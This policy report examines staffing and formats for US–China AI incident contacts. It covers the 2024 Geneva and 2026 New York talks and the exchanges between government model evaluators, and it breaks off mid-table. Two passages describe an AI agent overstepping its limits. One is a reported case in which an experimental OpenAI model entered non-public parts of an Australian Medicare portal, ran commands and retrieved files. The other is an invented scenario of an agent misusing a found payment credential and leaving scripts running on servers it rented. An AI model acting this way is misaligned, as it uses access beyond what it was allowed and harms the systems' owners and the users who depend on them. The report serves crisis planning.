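# Choosing participants and formats for peacetime AI safety contacts between rival states

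## What an AI emergency would demand of a contact in a rival state

An AI safety contact between states is a way for people in one country to exchange information with people in another about dangerous behaviour by AI systems. It can be a telephone line, a pair of officials whose names each side knows, a regular meeting of experts or a standing working group. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November did not specify who would staff the line or which incidents it would be used for.

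Such contacts exist for AI emergencies, which are serious, fast-moving events that involve an AI system and cross borders or might do so. Examples include a model acting outside its developer's control and an AI-driven cyberattack of unclear origin. No emergency between rivals has publicly tested any of these contacts. Judgments about them therefore rest on who staffs them, what they have produced and how well similar channels in other fields worked under strain.

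### Why the contact has to exist beforehand

When a government finds an intruder in its banking or electricity networks, officials must decide quickly whether another state is responsible. At first they have mostly technical evidence, such as where the traffic comes from, which tools the intruder uses and which systems it enters. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions on computers itself, can leave much the same traces as a team of state hackers even if nobody ordered an intrusion. Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents to tell each other about or what each should do after a warning, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

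A company, either the AI agent's developer or the customer running it, holds the records that could correct a mistaken account of the emergency: the instructions the agent was given, the log of what it did and the number of copies still running. The developer's own government may know no more than the victim's. An outage in payments or power also pushes leaders to decide within hours. Two governments with no established contact would spend those hours working out whom to call, whether the caller is genuine and what the other side means when it calls a model "contained".

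A state that had attacked deliberately would also call and say it was an accident, so a contact's word alone cannot clear a state of suspicion. Evidence that the victim's own analysts can check is more persuasive, such as a log whose entries match the times of the failures they saw, or a shutdown that takes effect at the minute the other side promised. A history of earlier messages that turned out to be true also helps, and states can build one only by using the contact in peacetime.

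### Reachable, authoritative, technically fluent

Three tests follow from these needs. A contact is *reachable* if it answers within the time the event allows, even at night, on holidays or while political relations are frozen. It is *authoritative* if the person answering can speak for those who can act, or reach them quickly, and the other side is likely to believe that person. It is *technically fluent* if that person can understand evidence about a model's behaviour, and ask and answer questions about it, without a long briefing.

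Hardly anyone can interpret the technical evidence, speak for their state and respond immediately. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year can read its action log in minutes, but she speaks for her employer, so a foreign government has no reason to treat her assurances as her state's. A deputy foreign minister can give assurances on the state's behalf but would need someone to explain the log before relaying what it shows. The duty officer in a round-the-clock operations room can answer at once but usually lacks both the engineer's knowledge and the minister's authority.

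Improving a contact in one respect can weaken it in another. More senior people are harder to reach at three in the morning, and governments often suspend high-level talks to show displeasure, which closes the line when tension is high. Including technical staff creates a different risk, because a detailed question about the other side's model can reveal what the questioner's own laboratories can do. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust between the two governments could delay progress.

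### Tracks, and who holds what

Diplomats sort international talks by whom the participants speak for. Track 1 means official talks. Track 2 means talks among people outside government, such as professors, retired generals and company researchers. In track 1.5, serving officials attend in a personal capacity alongside outside experts. Only track 1 can commit a state. Participants in the unofficial tracks can speak more freely, can often keep meeting when governments have stopped, and can include the engineers whom official delegations tend to lack. However, someone has to pass on what they learn for it to reach decision-makers.

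These labels fit the United States better than China, where many leading universities and research institutes belong to the state and a nominally unofficial participant may report to an official one. They also don't separate people by what they know or how fast they can act, since a foreign minister and a night-shift officer at a national cyber centre are both track 1. For an emergency, it is more useful to ask what each group knows and can do.

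| Group | United States | China | What its people know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | The agent's task, its logs, how many copies are running | Cut off the model; cannot speak for the state |
| Government evaluators | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | How models behave in tests for dangerous abilities | Interpret evidence and advise; seldom give orders |
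| Cyber agencies | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, National Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration of China, the national emergency response team CNCERT | Network traffic, known intruders, the state of the victim's systems | Staff a night desk, alert operators, block traffic |
| Ministries | State, Treasury | Foreign Affairs, Industry and Information Technology | The other side's positions, effects on trade and finance | Deliver an official message |
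| Leaders' offices | White House and National Security Council staff | Central bodies of the Communist Party | What others have passed up to them | Order retaliation or hold it back |

Those in the top row know the most about the model, and those in the bottom row have the most power over the state's response. An accurate account of a runaway agent has to pass down the rows in the developer's country, across to the rival, and through a similar chain there, and each handover takes time and loses detail. The obstacles differ by country. Chinese ministries carry out policy that Party bodies set, so an official on the line may need permission before saying anything new. In the United States, private firms own the best models, and officials would have to get the logs from those firms. Some of the agencies best equipped to answer a call at night are also hard for a rival to trust. The National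 Security Agency spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and Chinese officials would weigh its assurances with that in mind.

### A real case between allies: the Medicare statistics incident

In June 2026 an AI agent crossed a border without instructions to break in anywhere. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, which was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures and, by the company's account, found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files, reviewed source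 code and wrote files, all in search of the spending figures. OpenAI found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

OpenAI was slow to send the warning, and Services Australia was slow to act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the warning's path from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It dates the intrusion to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message at 2.12 pm the next day, a Friday,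 during their daily check of the inbox. The cybersecurity team began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September.

That day Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber agency, about the incident, according to Guardian reporting collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog digest of press coverage. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email, Information Age found. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI had a much more direct route to the government, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, earlier that month. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the incident.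 OpenAI also notified three other public bodies whose sites its models had used, one each on 10, 18 and 24 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese described unauthorised access to public and non-public files and a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting unacceptable. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have handled its response better. In November the government announced a new AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies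 to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026).

Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but it was not quickly reachable because the email went to an inbox that staff opened once a day. The email passed from one security team to another, and neither had the authority to speak for anyone outside its own organisation. The only conversation between people who could have acted immediately did not cover the subject.

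The technical facts were also less settled than OpenAI's first message suggested. In its email of 10 September, the company's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Reporters at the cybersecurity news site The Record, whose work Bot Mutiny summarises, examined archived versions of the portal and found that its code sent visitors' queries to a guest entrance that required no login. They thought the files the agent wrote might be chart images that the portal routinely produces. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told them it was still unclear whether the event amounted to a hack. OpenAI had delayed its notice so that it could finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but it now accepts that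 it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In an emergency, a contact would have to work with preliminary findings, including any errors, and with later corrections.

Australia and the United States are treaty allies, and Australian ministers treated the affair as a company's failure. The intrusion was also long over when the email arrived, so nobody had to decide anything quickly. Between rivals, the same evidence of commands run on a government server and credentials taken from it would look like preparation for sabotage, whether an American company's machines had entered a Chinese ministry's network or the other way round.

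### An invented test incident

The following incident is fictional. It puts the same ingredients between two rivals and adds a clock.

A company in state A sells an AI agent that does back-office work. A merchant assigns it a backlog of failed refunds. The agent finds a working credential for a payment processor in state B and begins to issue and reverse thousands of transfers. To finish sooner, it rents servers and leaves scripts running on them. No official in A knows about this, and officials in B see only the effects.

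**Hour 0.** It is nine in the evening in B, on the eve of a public holiday. Card payments fail at two large banks, and engineers trace the traffic to a data centre in A. Relations are bad, and B's security officials suspect an attack. Whoever answers in A will have no facts yet. A live voice, an honest "we do not know" and a fixed time for the next call would already be worth a good deal. Officials in B need to ask:

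- Is any part of your government doing this, or aware of it?
- Who owns the machines that this traffic comes from?
- Who will call us back, when, and on which line?

**Hour 2.** Analysts in B notice that the intruder tries endless small variations of the same request and leaves notes in plain language about refunds. They suspect an AI agent and can name the likely developer. From here on a duty officer without technical help can only relay messages, and each relay takes minutes that the banks do not have. The useful person is an engineer at the company, with someone official on the call to vouch for her. The questions are now:

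- Is this your company's model, and who set it to work, on what task?
- Can you stop it now, and what happens to half-finished transfers if you do?
- How many copies are running, and where?
- Which of our credentials does it hold?
- If we block these addresses, is the agent likely to find another way in?

**Hour 6.** The company has cut the agent off from its model and told B so. Payments go on failing, because the scripts on the rented servers are still running. To officials in B the assurance now looks like a lie. Their leaders are meeting, news sites are calling it an attack, and the armed forces have offered to disable the servers in A. An engineer's word no longer suffices. B's leaders need an answer from someone they recognise as speaking for A's leadership, together with evidence their own analysts can test:

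- Does your head of government state that A did not order this and is not exploiting it?
- Why did the failures continue after the company reported a shutdown?
- Will you take down the remaining servers yourselves, and by when?
- If we disable them, will you treat that as an attack on you?
- Which logs can our analysts see tonight?

**Hour 24.** Most payments work again. The urgent calls give way to slower technical work, which will last for weeks and needs the same people on both sides each day:

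- How can our engineers tell whether anything of the agent remains?
- Which other systems in B did it enter?
- Which of your statements from the first day were wrong?
- Who else is running this agent, and could the same thing happen tomorrow?
- What will each government say in public, and do the two accounts agree?

The hour 6 answer would be much harder to give if an intelligence officer in A had noticed the open access at hour 3 and used it to copy data from B's banks. The disruption would still be an accident, but the assurance that A was not exploiting it would be false, and the official who gave it might not know that.

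## The official US–China AI talks of 2024 and 2026

The United States and China have opened official talks on AI twice. In May 2024, the Biden administration sent security and technology-policy officials to Geneva to meet a delegation under the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Those talks stopped after one meeting. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier discussed AI in New York during a round of trade negotiations. Within a week, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel.

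### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 had two American chairs: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired for China. According to the ministry's readout, officials from China's science, planning, industry and cyberspace authorities and staff from the US Commerce Department also took part.

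Each side described how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had also raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, China protested against American restrictions on its AI sector and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology.

Some American critics blame the poor result on Beijing's choice of delegates. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting a mismatch. They say Washington sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026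 talks began, faults both delegations. It describes them as generalist diplomats and security staff, with nobody from an institution that had both the skill to assess the most capable models and authority over them.

The delegation lists fit the Asia Society's view better. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and neither government's public account mentions anyone whose job was to test models. But Beijing sent more than diplomats. Its delegation included officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, which write and enforce many of China's AI rules. The complaint is stronger when applied to who was in charge. Yang's department handles relations with the United States as a whole, so its officials had good reason to treat export controls as part of the subject. The Asia Society notes that Beijing did not give the lead to the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control,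 which deals with some AI questions.

The two governments never held a second round. On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public evidence does not show that the Geneva delegations drafted or negotiated that statement. The Asia Society lists the two events in order without claiming that one led to the other. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement was a parallel declaration by the two leaders and created no office, contact or duty to inform the other side.

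The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy position then lapsed when the US administration changed. The Asia Society attributes the channel's lapse mainly to staffing, saying that no institution with technical capacity and authority over AI models was responsible for the talks. That is plausible, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of politics, since new presidents often drop their predecessors' dialogues. Still, a permanent agency with its own counterpart in Beijing would have had career staff with a reason to ask for the next meeting.

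### AI joins the trade talks

Interest in official talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. No Chinese institution was among them, and the company's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

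The next month Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Beijing presented this as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement for some time, according to the Asia Society.

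Bessent was an unusual choice, since the Treasury has little history in AI policy. But he had a long-standing interest in the technology, and Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue grew. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the Treasury was also helping the 11 largest American banks patch weaknesses that the new models might expose. Bessent told CNBC that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, implying that American willingness to talk depends partly on keeping a lead.

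China's choice of lead took longer to emerge. In July MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi's chief of staff. The senior Chinese official turned out to be He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs trade talks with Washington. Some accounts pair Bessent with Liao Min, a vice finance minister, but the official announcements give Liao no such title. Liao does do some work on AI. On 6 November he discussed trade relations and AI in Beijing with the chairman of General Atlantic, an American investment firm, according to a short Yicai news item, *财政部副部长廖岷会见美国泛大西洋投资集团董事长福特* (2026).

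The first AI session took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, in a room lent by the bank JPMorgan at its headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described the system as a way of communicating and did not liken it to anything as formal as a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not open to negotiation, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. The Chinese side confirmed that AI had come up but did not respond publicly to the proposal. Working-level teams continued the talks the next day.

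On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", held during that mechanism's eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same briefing covered tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. The spokesperson said follow-up with the Americans would also run through the trade mechanism.

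### Two announcements of one agreement

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) sets the two passages side by side, and they are nearly identical. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

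The American and Chinese texts differ in two places. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, yet the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

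The difference in dates matters little, but the difference in names could matter more if nobody defines the terms. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incident" that way might decide that it didn't cover an ordinary back-office agent out of control in a bank's payment system. The White House clearly means AI in general, so a one-line definition would remove the problem.

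Neither text specifies what counts as an incident, how soon a warning must follow, which office sends or receives it, or what the recipient should do. Christopher LaRoche's complaint about missing alert criteria therefore applies to both. According to EconoTimes, he cited the Cold War contact between Washington and Moscow as an example of how rivals can communicate in a crisis.

Alert criteria are hard to write because applying a severity threshold requires information that officials lack at the start. The American proposal covers incidents that amount to national security events. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal would probably have fallen below that threshold at first, since the company's staff saw an agent looking for spending figures. A government that found the same agent on its own servers, with no explanation, might place the incident well above it. A rule based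 on the type of event would be easier to apply early. For example, each side could promise to report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other's government or banking networks, whatever the damage. This would produce more messages, many of them trivial, but it would also give the people staffing the line some practice.

Even a good rule would bind only governments, which can report only what they know. Neither text mentions companies. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the leaders announced no such arrangement.

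Statements from each side suggest that they also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed it but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a fuller Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November.

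Yuyuan Tantian described three possible directions for that work. The first was a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report. The third was to include AI governance in wider exchanges open to more countries. The reporting rules are close to what LaRoche found missing, but penalties for not reporting would go beyond Bessent's idea of a line of communication, and bringing in other countries would face Kratsios's objection. If these differences persist, the technical staff may be unable to agree on a notification form until their superiors have settled what the dialogue is for.

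### Shenzhen, and the November round

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Much of the rest of the speech concerned trade, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products.

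Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue.

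Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments hold to that account, the understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi's published words are more general and do not single out the military, so for now the stronger version rests on Bessent's description. Like the Lima statement, it sets out a principle but does not establish a point of contact.

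It is unclear whether the two governments held the separate round they had promised for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that they had announced no date for it separate from the summit. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the talks should cover next, still described the dialogue as set for November. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, met without publicity or let the date slip. No public list of participants exists for such a round.

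The September texts record an agreement to establish the incident channel, and Bessent's November speech also described it as a future step. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, still treated establishing it as something the presidents might discuss in Shenzhen. The public statements from that meeting add no staffing plan or threshold for sending an alert.

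### What finance officials bring, and what they lack

The 2024 and 2026 talks put very different people in the room, as the following comparison shows.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leads | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Scott Bessent, Treasury; Jamieson Greer, Trade Representative |
| Chinese leads | Yang Tao, Foreign Ministry | He Lifeng, vice premier; Li Chenggang, trade negotiator |
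| Level | Senior officials below the rank of minister | Cabinet and Politburo members |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | The eighth round of trade consultations |
| Model evaluators publicly named | None | None |
| Chip export controls | Raised by China as a grievance | Excluded, according to Greer |
| What followed | No second round | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |

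The great advantage of the 2026 format is its participants' authority. Bessent runs a department that the Asia Society describes as close to the president, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo. In the invented refund-agent emergency, a call from Bessent to He would have given officials the assurance they needed at hour 6. In the Geneva format, an acting special envoy would have called a department head, who would have had to pass the message up through several levels.

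Trade talks also provide a schedule of meetings. The consultations had reached their eighth round by September, and Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, with a fourth meeting expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Officials can add AI to an agenda that both sides already want to pursue, and those who discuss it have met often enough to know each other. Finance officials also have close links to the banking system, which is one of the systems a runaway agent would be likely to harm. In the invented emergency, the first sign is failed card payments, which a finance ministry would hear about early.

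The drawback of using the trade channel for AI talks is that a trade dispute can affect them directly. The two governments quarrelled in that channel during the summer. He Lifeng used a video call with Bessent in July to raise concerns about new American trade curbs, Global Times reported. On the American side, a source familiar with the talks accused China of adopting measures that created risks for US firms and warned of "consequences", according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). There were further strains in the autumn. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to end on 10 November, the day of Bessent's speech. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data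 centres.

The contact has survived so far. The July quarrel did not prevent the New York session, and the chip restrictions did not stop the leaders from discussing AI in Shenzhen. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because both presidents wanted their summits to go ahead throughout those months. A breakdown of the trade talks would be a harder test, because the Commerce Ministry placed the AI follow-up inside the trade mechanism. A government that suspended the trade talks would have to make a special effort to keep the AI talks going.

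Trade negotiators may also be tempted to use warnings as bargaining chips, or may suspect the other side of doing so. Greer's exclusion of chip controls reduces that risk but does not remove it. AsiaOne reported that, in the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Bessent may well be right about the attacks. But He Lifeng would remember that remark if Bessent called him about a Chinese model, and would have to judge whether Bessent was asking for help or beginning to make an accusation.

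The format is weakest on technical knowledge. The Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate the many American agencies that want a place in the talks. He Lifeng's portfolio covers finance, commerce and trade, while the bodies that regulate, test or police AI in China mostly report to other leaders. Neither principal could be expected to read an AI agent's action log, and the public record lists no technical deputies who could.

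A trade mechanism that meets by appointment also does not make either side reachable at night. Al-Sayed discusses a precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 and which still provide a line around the clock. A finance-led dialogue could commission a similar line, run by duty officers. Ministers would handle the political message, and the line would stay open even when they were unavailable or not speaking to each other.

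### An institution that neither state has

It is hard to decide which technical staff to add. The Asia Society argues that neither country has a single institution that can test models, review threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and obtain political approval. In both countries, different institutions handle these functions. It calls the resulting split between knowledge and power the expertise–authority gap.

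In the United States the clearest example is CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it test their advanced models, and the Asia Society considers it the largest pool of such expertise in the government. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release or give companies orders. Its political position is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

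Other American agencies have some of the relevant expertise or authority. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but the Asia Society doubts that an intelligence service should join the opening stages of talks with China. The National Cyber Director's office has sought the lead on the most capable models, although its mandate is mainly to coordinate cyber defence. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a classified setting since April 2024. An executive order of June 2026 began to link some of this work. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release so that agencies can assess its cyber abilities. The process covers few risks beyond cyber.

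In China, the gap has more political layers. The Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services for public use, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees technical standards, and the security ministries handle threats. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, but the Asia Society assesses that it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct any of them. The Commerce Ministry has trade tools but not the authority to align the military, security and industrial agencies. An official from the Foreign or Commerce Ministry could meet an American counterpart in good faith and still be unable to find out what happened inside a Chinese laboratory.

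China also has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and institutes. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. An American agency seeking a counterpart would therefore have to choose one member or wait for Beijing to choose. One candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist. The Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads a Beijing AI safety institute, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side.

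This analysis explains the talks' slow progress without assuming that either side is insincere. If two leaders endorse a channel but no agency is responsible for it, the channel is announced and nobody is assigned to write the procedure. That matches the situation since September fairly well. The argument has limits, because governments under pressure can appoint a lead official in a day, and Washington gave Bessent the AI brief without creating an institution first. Either state could name a duty office and a technical deputy without having a perfect agency, but the people named would be more likely to lack access to the logs, or to the leader, when they need it.

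The Asia Society expects the remedy to take at least one to two years. Technical bodies would exchange methods under the supervision of security and diplomatic officials, starting with risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. An incident channel cannot wait for all of that, so each side needs to decide, at least for the interim, who will get the facts from a company.

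### Whom to send, and what to ask of them

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts. If Beijing sends a politically powerful official, they think Washington should send one of equal authority, along with specialists from the agencies that understand models. They cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks a figure such as Cai Qi would help only if both sides also brought people with knowledge of cyber operations, intelligence and AI laboratories. Their reasoning draws on the Geneva talks, where they think the two sides had prepared for different conversations.

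The advice to pair a minister with an expert was written for scheduled meetings, but it also suits an emergency. Pairing works only if the two have dealt with each other before. A minister who first meets the expert during the crisis may not know how far to trust what the expert says.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want to limit the talks to a short list of technical risks, leaving out export controls, China's access to American models and its preference for releasing models openly. Each side would share methods and take its own precautions without demanding a concession in return. In July they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than the next phase could deliver, but suggested that the parties might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happened. By September the two governments had gone somewhat further and agreed to an incident channel,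 though they had not agreed on red lines.

Unofficial talks could supply much of the technical exchange, and some already do. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that an official track is still necessary because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage. At a Brookings event on 6 October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said that "that kind of green light from the top in China" matters even if the dialogue looks limited at first. Chan hoped that the November meeting would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, and he thought both feasible. The limited early exchanges he favours could draw on public information about worrying incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical topics in model testing that officials could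 discuss without binding commitments.

Chan's argument fits a system in which officials may need permission before they say anything new. The leaders' agreement in September provides some of that permission, but it does not guarantee that the official on the line will have anything useful to say. Neither of the two results Chan hoped for has been publicly delivered.

At the same event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was the right framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied. He said the two governments see the risks differently and nobody has the data such a negotiation would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject. His doubts have a practical basis. Negotiators of a nuclear treaty can agree to count launchers, but there is no comparable unit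 for an AI model's dangerous abilities, and developers can copy a model or change it after an inspection.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the talks to go further and produce agreements that would place some limits on AI development in China and modest limits on American capabilities. Lewis's objections apply fully to that goal, because each side would need to check the other's compliance. They apply much less to an incident line, because two governments can agree to answer a telephone, test it every month and report certain events without measuring each other's models or agreeing on the long-term danger. They would still need a common list of reportable events, but negotiating one is a far smaller task than negotiating a treaty, and the finance officials could hand it to their technical staff.

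## Exchanges between government AI evaluators

The finance officials who lead the US–China talks need colleagues who can read an AI agent's action log. Government evaluators, such as the staff of CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are obvious candidates. Testing practice is also one of the subjects Bessent wants the two countries to discuss.

To test an agent, evaluators usually put it in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to prevent harm outside it. They give the agent a task and some tools, such as a simulated bank account, and record its reasoning, its actions and their results. People, sometimes helped by a second AI model acting as a judge, then read the record and decide whether the agent behaved safely. In the invented refund emergency, officials would have to read much the same kind of record, except that the agent would be moving real money. Evaluators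 have practice reading such records and, unlike company engineers, they work for the state.

### The international network and its joint tests

Evaluators from friendly countries have already worked on the same tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes a mid-2026 meeting in Seoul, does not list China as a member.

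The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise followed in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its multilingual part. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. Some of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

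| | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for cyber |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, one closed and one open-weight |
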